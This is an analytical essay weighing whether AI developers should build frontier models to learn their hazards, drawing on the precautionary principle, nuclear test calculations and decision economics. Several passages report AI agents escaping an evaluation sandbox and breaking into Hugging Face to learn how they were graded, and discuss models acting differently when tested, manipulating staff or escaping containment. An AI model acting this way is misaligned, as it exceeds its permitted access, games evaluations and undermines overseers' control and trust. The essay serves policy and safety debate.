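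The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that progress can look smooth while safety precautions suddenly stop working. He expects points at which a company's existing safety measures either fail or no longer match the new threats, and he thinks an ability that makes a failure more dangerous may also cause it. He names OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible jumps that have already happened.

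The evidence on prediction partly supports each position. Average ability has risen fairly steadily, as OpenAI's view requires, but safety depends mostly on particular abilities and dispositions, which have changed much less regularly. OpenAI did not claim the strong form of the premise, given its own caveat about lessons from earlier models.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's models would always differ so little. OpenAI has made large changes before, and GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2.

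In August 2026, Anthropic published some of the most direct evidence so far that lessons can transfer. It had AI agents built with its model Claude Opus 4.8 look for remedies for ten alignment failures, one at a time, all of kinds that a benchmark can score, such as deception. For all ten, the agents found remedies that improved the scores without making the models less capable. The best remedies also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop them. This is encouraging, but 4.7 times is a small increase by the industry's standards. The study also left out tasks where people cannot easily judge whether a remedy has worked, and such tasks are likely to become more common as models become more capable than their supervisors.

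Narayanan and Kapoor also expect continuity, but in AI's effects on society. Although they accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, they expect the effects to be gradual because organisations take years to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, listed among their main work in *At a glance*, argues that no threshold of ability will bring sudden impacts. If they are right, people will have time to learn even when models improve suddenly.

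But slow adoption protects people only from harms that come from adoption. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which no customer had adopted, got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that the companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

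Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that the incidents support continuity, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. But nobody would know about an incident that agents had hidden well, so the incidents show that some failures become public early, not that the worst ones will. Narayanan and Kapoor now want more than resilience. They call for legal liability for what companies' agents do, standards of internal governance, and much more work on control, meaning safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

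### Cheaper ways to learn

People should not build a more capable model to learn what they could learn from a weaker one. Anthropic accepted in 2023 that a commitment to experiment does not by itself require frontier models, but it gave four reasons for thinking smaller ones would not be enough. Some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. Researchers need to see how methods and hazards change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need convincing evidence of that, which Anthropic expected they could get only from large models.

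The last reason is uncomfortable because it implies that people may have to build a dangerous model to show that nobody should. The same company has described a way to avoid this. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, repeated the case for frontier models in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023), which he gave to a United States Senate forum that December. But he also proposed that researchers deliberately train traits such as deception into small models that are too weak to be dangerous, measure how these traits change with size, and use the results to anticipate when dangerous failures will emerge. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment without building a new frontier model.

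Defenders of frontier research can reply that weak models are bad at deceiving people. Anthropic compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's. Researchers who study weak models are in the grandmaster's position, so they learn little about supervising a model more capable than they are. This is a good point about the limits of weak models, but it also counts against building a stronger one to find out, because the researchers would then be in the novice's position and might not recognise its bad moves.

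The claim that lessons carry over to the next model is also in tension with the claim that nobody can learn them from smaller models. If lessons carry over well, researchers can learn most of what they need from smaller models and have little reason to build a larger one. If lessons carry over badly, researchers need the larger model to understand it, but what they learn will not make the one after it safe. To hold both premises, a defender has to say that lessons carry over a short step in ability but not a long one. This is plausible, and Anthropic's result with models 4.7 times larger is consistent with it. But it supports only short steps, each taken after researchers have learned what they can from the models they already have.

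### Training, release and the race to the frontier

A good argument for training a model does not by itself justify releasing it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have treated the two decisions separately. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude only when the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because of alignment failures and offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In its 2025 post, OpenAI had already listed options short of a full release for models with unacceptable risks. The company could test such a model in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools made by the model without releasing the model itself.

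Anyone who extends this argument from training models to releasing them must also claim that some hazards appear only in public use, that the public can bear the harm, and that the company can withdraw a model if releasing it proves to be a mistake. The first claim is true, as the sepsis tool showed, although Deployment Simulation has reduced the need to release a model to find the common hazards. The third is false for a model whose weights the company has published. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present models, but says it is worthwhile only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

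OpenAI also releases models to give society time to adapt and to let people benefit from AI, reasons that have little to do with discovering hazards. These may be good reasons, but releases also have drawbacks apart from anything people learn from them. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a huge increase in spending on AI and bring OpenAI capital and attention, and that this would have happened whether progress was continuous or not.

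A good argument for studying capable models does not by itself justify making the most capable one. Anthropic worried that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. That is a reason to keep up with other developers, but hardly to get ahead of them. If every developer stopped at today's level, today's models would be the frontier, and Anthropic's researchers could go on studying it. Kaplan says that researchers need to develop models inside their own company because they have to alter and retrain them as well as use them, but they could do that with models no more capable than those that already exist.

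Anthropic's concern about hazards that arise only in models near human ability does support building more capable models. However, people need to study those hazards only if somebody is going to build such models. Bowman thinks somebody will. He writes that, because of competition, weak regulation and the large potential benefits, safety researchers cannot count on having many years to wait. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about other developers, separate from the five premises. If companies or governments could agree to wait, the case for building a more capable model would be much weaker, though the case for studying existing ones would be just as strong.

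On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace its gains in capability, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the plan within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* (2026). A slower pace is consistent with the case for building models to find out how they behave. Correcting problems takes time, and the argument requires a company to understand each model before it starts the next.

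### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI's 2025 post gave GPT-2, a text generator the company announced in February 2019, as an example of excessive caution. At first the company published a version with 124 million weights and held back the full model, which had about 1.5 billion, because it feared malicious uses. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

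Outside researchers studied the model between these steps. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing out of ten, and OpenAI reports average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. But a centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

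Six years later, OpenAI attributed its initial refusal to release GPT-2 to the discontinuous view. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had worked on the release, objected in March 2025 that the company was rewriting history. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which was fully consistent with iterative deployment, and that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden progress.

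The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that the staged release was meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The reasons OpenAI gave at the time concerned misuse of that model. But Brundage exaggerated when he called the release "100% consistent" with the later policy. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI had first decided to withhold the full model and changed to a staged release in May, so part of the plan came after the announcement. OpenAI also seems to have amended its 2025 post. Mowshowitz quoted it as saying the company "didn't release the model", but the page now reads "initially didn't release the model".

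Brundage was more worried about the standard this history might set for later decisions. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist and implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", which he called a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. That standard would place the burden of proof on whoever wants to hold a model back. Mowshowitz made the related point that although the fears about GPT-2 look silly now, nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do in the hands of the public, and the caution delayed its release by about nine months. If people count every precaution as a mistake when nothing bad happens, they will take fewer precautions each time, whatever the actual risk.

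OpenAI did not explicitly adopt the standard that Brundage feared, and it wrote elsewhere in the same post that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Its later proposals partly meet his objection. OpenAI now wants safety documents before any frontier RL run continues, which would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, although the company's own managers would judge the documents.

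## The argument that ignorance calls for caution

People who want to hold frontier models back also start from the fact that nobody can foresee their hazards in detail, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. A frontier model could cause a catastrophe that nobody could undo.
2. Nobody can show that the probability of this is low.
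3. People can wait, or limit what they build, without running a comparable danger.
4. When all of this is true of an action, the people who want to take it must first show that it is safe enough.

If these premises are all true, developers should not build a frontier model until they have shown that it is safe enough. The claims about catastrophe, probability and waiting are factual, so people can argue about the evidence for them. The last premise, a rule about who bears the burden of proof, is a version of the precautionary principle, which governments have written into more and more environmental agreements since the 1980s.

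The argument does not require total ignorance of the probability of catastrophe. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) points out that people can know a probability more or less precisely. They may be able to say that the risk of a catastrophe is 2%, or only that it is between 1% and 10%, or they may have no estimate at all. If the catastrophe were the permanent loss of control over AI, a range of 1% to 10% would be a better reason for caution than having no estimate. So ignorance matters to the argument only because people who don't know the probability can't rule out one they would find unacceptable.

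They also need some reason to take the catastrophe seriously, or they would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that a colleague calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". For AI there is some evidence, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of their test environment and did something nobody had asked them to do. But that was far from an irreversible catastrophe, for which the evidence is still indirect.

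### Four versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Philosophers call this a weak version because it rules out one reason for delay without requiring any particular action.

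Applied to AI, the Rio version would stop a developer or a government from rejecting a cheap safeguard, such as cutting the training machines off from the internet, on the grounds that nobody has proved the model dangerous. It would not stop anybody from training a model. Sunstein thinks weak versions are trivial, because everyone already accepts that precautions do not require proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that people have often used the absence of proof to argue against regulation. For example, regulators disregarded the dangers of asbestos until scientists had established that it caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

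A stronger version comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the participants' statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They agreed that when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, people should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and that those who propose the activity should bear the burden of proof. They also agreed that the people the activity might affect must have a part in the decision, which must be open and democratic and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

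What the precautionary principle would forbid depends on the standard of proof. The organisers wrote that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness", which nobody could do for a frontier model or even for an ordinary product such as a bicycle. The encyclopedia calls it a misconception that proponents must prove safety with certainty, and says they only have to reach an agreed threshold. If evidence about earlier models and the containment is enough to reach that threshold, training can go ahead. If the threshold requires evidence about the new model itself, training can't start, because the model doesn't exist until it is trained. The Wingspread version would also rule out a review by the developer's own managers alone, since the people at risk would have no part in it.

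Shifting the burden of proof to companies gives them a reason to investigate whether their products are safe, however strict the standard is. A company that can carry on until somebody else finds a danger may prefer not to look. This matters a great deal for frontier models, because the developer controls the model, its training records and most of the computing power that a proper study would need. The encyclopedia also describes a compromise in which critics must offer some evidence that serious harm is possible, and developers must then supply information about what they are building.

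A developer could carry the burden of proof before release instead of before training. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, complained in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira that there is "nothing like the FDA for AI", the American agency that approves medicines. A drug company makes a new compound and tests it on animals and then on small groups of people to find out what it does, but has to convince the agency before selling it. Tegmark's opponent, the policy writer Dean Ball, doubted that a ban was necessary, because he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed to risk overthrowing the government.

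Both positions assume that a company can recognise a dangerous model once it has one, and that the danger begins at release. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, disputes both assumptions. He gives the example of a researcher simulating evolution who tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that had begun to reproduce faster. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, then went on multiplying quickly elsewhere. Korzekwa also argues that a capable AI might break into other systems, or manipulate the staff, while its makers are still training or testing it. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, supports this argument. A rule that applies only at release would therefore come too late for some hazards, and people who worry about them want proof of safety before training.

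The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in 2006, based on maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is more than 5. If the better result were 99% likely in both cases, this would be an absurd choice, with an expected payment of about 7 instead of about 15. Gardiner therefore uses the rule only when nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have realistic outcomes that nobody could accept.

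Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has called AI a prime example of a technology that governments should regulate in this way. Most people who fear a catastrophe would say that frontier models meet the conditions about probabilities, unacceptable outcomes and realism. The condition about gains is harder to meet, since many people care a lot about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. The cautious option also has to guarantee that the catastrophe won't happen. Gardiner's rule would therefore require a government to forbid dangerous training if it could stop all of it and thought the lost benefits small. But it's unclear what the rule requires of a single company, because others could still cause the catastrophe if that company held back.

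Maximin also does not really depend on ignorance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Some people cannot assign precise probabilities, so they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Others care more about bad outcomes even when they know how likely they are. Better forecasts of a model's behaviour could therefore satisfy the first group without satisfying the second.

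The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Where they hold, most other decision rules recommend the same precaution, and where they do not, Gardiner's core principle gives no guidance. Steel's own version starts from the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. People then have to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence they need and which precaution to take. These can differ from case to case, provided that the precaution is in proportion to the threat.

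Steel defines proportion with two tests. Under the consistency test, the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Under the efficiency test, people should choose the least burdensome of the precautions that pass. For a training run, the harm might be permanent loss of control, and the evidence might be experiments in which earlier models evaded their limits. If isolated machines, an outside review and a smaller increase in computing power would make the run safe enough, Steel's version would require those measures and allow the run. It would forbid the run only if nothing less burdensome would do. Somebody still has to judge whether the measures are enough, which is hard without knowing what the model will be able to do.

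### People who apply the argument to AI

In 2025, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, tried to put the burden of proof on a developer in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. OpenAI had listed "embracing uncertainty" among its principles and said it would learn from iterative deployment as well as from theory. Stewart thought it obvious that uncertainty was instead a reason to wait. He argued that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction, people should not build it until they know how to prevent that.

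He rejected the idea that caution is unscientific. He argued that people can test a theory against what has already happened, and that the history of life over the past 50,000 years supports the theory that more intelligent species have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. Many large animals, for example, died out around the time humans reached their region. He also argued that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone just to confirm a theory. His argument is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that only new models can provide evidence. But this history is very general evidence, which can support a warning about superintelligence but can't show whether the next frontier model is dangerous.

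MIRI's reply also compares OpenAI with companies that used uncertainty to defend their products. In 1954 the American tobacco industry told smokers that numerous scientists questioned the statistics linking cigarettes to lung cancer. In 1997 the oil company Mobil said in an advertisement that science would probably know more about global warming within a decade. This was five years after governments had adopted the Rio Declaration, so the declaration's weak principle is less trivial than Sunstein suggests. But the comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because the tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence of harm, while OpenAI openly says that AI could do great harm and claims that building it is the way to prevent that.

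Stewart's best argument is about OpenAI's hope that more capable AI can help it work out how to align superintelligence, an approach it admits is "not yet proven". An AI able to solve such a hard problem might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability would come first, or by how much. OpenAI's uncertainty about this is therefore a reason to doubt its plan. Stewart concludes that if a company says it is making something far more intelligent than people, doesn't know how to control it, and thinks it could cause extinction, the company must show that it will not.

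The Future of Life Institute turned a similar idea into a public demand with its Superintelligence Statement, which Bloomberg reported on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

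The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted more than 50,000 signatures. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It also reports that, in a poll of Americans the institute released, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

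Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could well cause human extinction. That fits the condition about scientific consensus, which puts the burden of proof on the builders. But the condition about public support would let the public refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed it would be safe. The Wingspread participants similarly wanted the people affected to take part in decisions.

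The prohibition covers only superintelligence, so developers could still train frontier models that fall short of it. But nobody can say exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a government would have to set a limit some way below that point, perhaps on computing power, and would forbid some harmless models as a result. CFG likewise wants governments to define in advance which kinds of system are too risky to develop. The statement also leaves open how scientists could agree that a system nobody has built will be safe. If they could do so only by studying a superintelligence, the prohibition would be permanent.

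### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein mainly objects to strong versions of the principle, which require governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation carries possible risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. For example, training a frontier model might lead to a catastrophe, but a ban on training might leave people without a vaccine in the next pandemic. In 2025, Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, asked whether the principle could help people decide about AI. It answered "probably not", partly because nobody could yet judge whether the harms of AI or the loss of its benefits would be worse.

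One reply is to limit the precautionary principle to severe harms for which there is some evidence. That removes many trivial conflicts, but Steel shows that some conflicts remain, because a precaution can also cause severe harms that are well supported by evidence. If some evidence of a possible catastrophe is enough to stop a training run, then some evidence that a pause would give a reckless government the lead is enough to rule out the pause.

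Other defenders of precaution say that doing harm is worse than failing to do good. Steel doesn't accept this as a defence of regulation, since a government that bans something is also acting and may do harm. The reply works better for a company deciding whether to train a model. If it doesn't train the model, it does nothing to the patients the model might have helped, but if it trains a dangerous one, it harms the victims itself. Sunstein's objection is therefore weaker against a developer's own restraint than against a law.

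Steel answers Sunstein with the consistency test. A rule against any activity that could possibly lead to a catastrophe would forbid the training run, but it would also forbid the ban, which could possibly lead to a catastrophe too. The rule fails the test, so its supporters have to give it up rather than apply it only to training. They could instead require more evidence, and stop an activity only when experiments or incidents have shown how it could lead to catastrophe. There is some evidence of this kind about training very capable models, but hardly any that delaying one run by six months would be catastrophic, so this rule could justify a delay. It might not justify threatening war to stop another country's training run, because we know that wars can be catastrophic. Steel gives preemptive war as an example of a precaution that his principle could fail to justify.

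Precaution can be consistent, then, but the consistency test doesn't determine which precautions are right for AI. People still have to compare the evidence on the dangers of training with that on the dangers of delay, and Sunstein is right that advocates of caution often study only the dangers of training.

Sunstein also suspects that the principle appeals to people because losses trouble them more than missed gains do, and because they distrust what is new. Ethics Unwrapped describes an opposite bias, in which the profits from a product on sale now seem more real than a disaster that may never happen. Pointing out these biases doesn't show who is right about AI.

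### What people lose by waiting

The benefits lost by waiting may include lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strongest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine becomes far more powerful. He finds that if only the interests of existing people count, accepting even a high probability of catastrophe may often be worthwhile. In many of his models, though, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

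Advocates of precaution can reply that the surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but a developer would be risking the lives of billions of people who have not agreed. The Superintelligence Statement's second condition addresses this problem. The result also depends on leaving out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out but little if superintelligence came ten years later. And a patient whose surgeon is improving quickly has a good reason to postpone the operation. How long people should wait has to be calculated, and it depends on how fast the danger falls in the meantime.

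Some theorists of precaution do count lost benefits. They prefer minimax regret, a rule that compares how far each option could fall short of the best available result and chooses the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth 100 if all goes well and −1,000 if there is a catastrophe, while waiting is worth 0 either way. Training the model might leave people 1,000 worse off than waiting, while waiting might leave them only 100 worse off than training. So minimax regret favours waiting, as maximin does. It would favour training only if the lost benefits were greater than the harm of the catastrophe, and a short delay normally loses far less than the whole benefit. Bostrom's argument is important because he claims that, for people alive today, delay can be almost as bad as a catastrophe.

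### Restraint by a single developer

Even if waiting would be better for everyone, one company may achieve nothing by waiting alone. Its competitors would carry on, and if it were the most careful company, those still building would be less careful on average. Competition has weakened safety before. In 2018 one of Uber's driverless cars killed a pedestrian after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because, according to CFG, they worried it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles. Ethics Unwrapped reports that AI companies have largely abandoned the voluntary assurances they gave the Biden administration in 2023, especially since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025.

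These examples show that people cannot rely on voluntary restraint, but most of those who call for precaution are not asking for it. The Superintelligence Statement calls for a prohibition that would apply to everyone, and CFG wants countries to cooperate on AI so that they have less reason to race. Jack Clark notes in *Import AI 421* that researchers at MIRI have published a paper on the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. Whether companies and governments could agree on limits and enforce them is a practical question. If they couldn't, waiting would carry a comparable danger, and the argument for caution would fail for any single developer.

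The objection proves less than developers sometimes suggest, though. Each company cites the others as its reason to continue, so the race goes on partly because they all accept the same excuse. A company also affects how fast the race goes, particularly if it is in the lead. A competitor's recklessness is no reason to omit precautions that hardly slow a company down, such as cutting training machines off from the internet. At most, the objection justifies keeping up with competitors when falling behind would make a catastrophe more likely. It can't justify building a model to learn about its hazards, since a company that builds to keep up would do so whether or not it learned anything.

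### Two nuclear calculations

A developer who must show that something is safe before trying it needs a theory good enough to replace the trial. Physicists faced this problem with nuclear weapons, and two cases show how their calculations could succeed or fail.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion releases heat, so the reaction might spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test this without risking the world. Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not happen, and the Americans exploded the first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report for the Los Alamos laboratory.

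The reaction could spread only if the burning nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei would fuse at such temperatures, so they assumed the highest rate that seemed physically possible. Even at that rate, the gas would lose energy about 1.6 times as fast as it gained it in the least favourable case. They therefore did not need to know the actual rate to conclude that the reaction would not spread. They still wrote that more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

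The other calculation was for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it produced about 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and assumed that lithium-7, the larger share, would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and a far larger blast. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

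Bravo's designers were experts in a well-developed science, and they had already exploded a large hydrogen device in 1952. But that device used liquid deuterium instead of lithium, so they learned nothing from it about lithium-7. They mistakenly relied on the yield they expected instead of calculating the largest yield possible. If they had assumed that all of the lithium would react, as the earlier team had assumed the highest possible rate for nitrogen, they would have predicted a much larger yield. The test revealed the error and physicists corrected their theory, which is how building to find out is supposed to work, but the fallout harmed people in its path.

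The atmospheric calculation had a similar weakness. It would have failed if the physicists had overlooked another source of energy, as Bravo's designers did, and a factor of 1.6 is a narrow margin when the whole world is at stake. So a safety calculation needs both an upper limit on the possible harm and good reason to think it leaves out nothing important.

Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. The scaling laws predict a model's loss closely, but nobody knows how to convert a loss into a limit on the model's ability to deceive people or break into computers. A developer who trains a more capable model is therefore in much the same position as Bravo's designers, though the designers at least had a list of reactions to check.

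Developers can set some limits without such a theory. A model that is plainly weaker than those already in wide use is unlikely to bring a new kind of catastrophe, so developers need little proof of safety before training it. For a stronger model, they can try to limit its access rather than its abilities. A model on machines with no outside connection cannot send messages over the internet, however capable it is. But developers have to think of every way out, including through the people who work with the model. Korzekwa mentions researchers in Israel who turned the memory of a computer without Wi-Fi into a radio transmitter. The OpenAI model that reached the internet needed only a configuration error to do so.

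If governments required evidence that the containment is sound and that the model is only slightly more capable than models people have already studied, a careful developer might be able to provide it. But nobody can provide a calculation like the one for the atmosphere for a much more capable model, so governments that required one would be forbidding such models until somebody developed the theory.

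## When information is worth the risk of getting it

People can learn something by building a model or by waiting, and both options have drawbacks. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly about land, roads and pollution, and have worked out when each option is better.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much learning it before a decision improves the outcome on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in ten chance of being hazardous, and that building it produces a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 90 if it is hazardous. The average gain from building it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as from not building it. If the developer could learn beforehand whether the model was hazardous, it would build the model only if it was safe and gain 9 on average. The information is therefore worth 9, and the developer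 should accept a loss of up to 9 to get it.

Information is worth less when it is unlikely to change the decision. If a hazardous model caused a loss of only 5, building without testing would bring an expected 8.5, and perfect information would add just 0.5. An imperfect test can be worthless when the danger is too great. Suppose a hazardous model causes a loss of 1,000 and the test misses one hazardous model in five. About 2% of the models that pass will still be hazardous, and a 2% chance of losing 1,000 outweighs a gain of 10. The developer should not build the model even if it passes, so it has no reason to run the test. Testing can justify building a very dangerous model only if the test is very accurate.

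The developer also has to subtract what it takes to get the information. That is usually money or time, but running a model to see whether it is dangerous can cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. So the developer has to compare the value of a test with its danger and with what people could learn more safely by waiting.

### Learning by waiting

Waiting is most useful before an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers showed that planners who base such decisions on average outcomes and ignore what they will learn later make irreversible choices too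 often. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

Suppose a government could flood a valley for a dam. The dam would bring a gain of 1 in the first period. In the second, it would bring either a gain of 6 or a loss of 4, with equal chances, because nobody yet knows how valuable the valley's wildlife is. The second period averages a gain of 1, so building now brings 2 on average, while waiting and building later brings 1. A planner who looks only at averages would build now.

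But suppose biologists will have studied the wildlife by the second period. A planner who waits can then build only if the news is good, which is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. That makes waiting better than building, and the planner who ignored the research undervalued waiting by 2. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. The planner cares only about the average result, so the effect does not depend on a dislike of risk.

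Waiting is not always best before an irreversible decision. If the dam brought 3 in the first period, building now would bring 4, and the government should go ahead. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only when the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. The reason to wait also disappears if the decision can be freely reversed. If the government could remove the dam free of charge, it could build now, collect 1, and remove the dam on bad news, for an average return of 4. Similarly, a company that plans to publish a model's weights has more reason to wait for information than one that can switch the model off.

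Unlike the dam, many decisions are about how much of something to do, and the harm builds up with the amount. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people facing such a decision should hold back now because scientists will know more later. They modelled a product that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic, as asbestos did. The damage comes in the second period and depends on total consumption. Between the periods, researchers produce evidence about how toxic the product is. The economists compared two societies that face the same risk but expect different amounts of evidence.

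Expecting more evidence affects present consumption in two opposite ways. A society that will know more later can adjust its consumption to the danger, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its future consumption will also vary more, because it will depend on the news, and that is a reason to be careful now. The economists measure how people respond to a less certain future with a quantity called prudence, which determines how much they save when their future income becomes less predictable. If v is the usefulness, or utility, that people get from consumption, then

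- risk aversion is A = −v″/v′
- prudence is P = −v‴/v″

The expected evidence makes it right to consume less now only if P is at least 2A. With the common utility formula v(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a larger γ means a stronger dislike of risk, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, so P is at least 2A only if γ is no more than 1. A person whose γ is exactly 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved their wealth, and the expected evidence would not affect how much they consumed now. Surprisingly, then, people willing to take that bet should cut back because evidence is coming, and the most risk-averse people should not.

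Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. In their simulation with γ at 0.5, expecting the largest amount of evidence they considered, rather than none, cut present consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when they also assumed that nobody could remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With γ at 2, expecting more evidence raised consumption if the stock was reversible, and had mixed effects if it was not. The irreversibility effect always favours caution in their model, but other effects can outweigh it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

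The paper therefore gives only limited support to the precautionary principle. It shows when the prospect of learning is an additional reason to hold back, but people may have other good reasons for caution, such as the size of the danger.

### Adopting a technology that could be disastrous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might lead to a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector using the new technology in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of these sectors could not switch back. People become more confident that no disaster will happen as time passes without one.

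The economists illustrated the model with rough numbers:

- The initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20%, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.
- If it is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average.
- Half of the sectors that use it cannot switch back.
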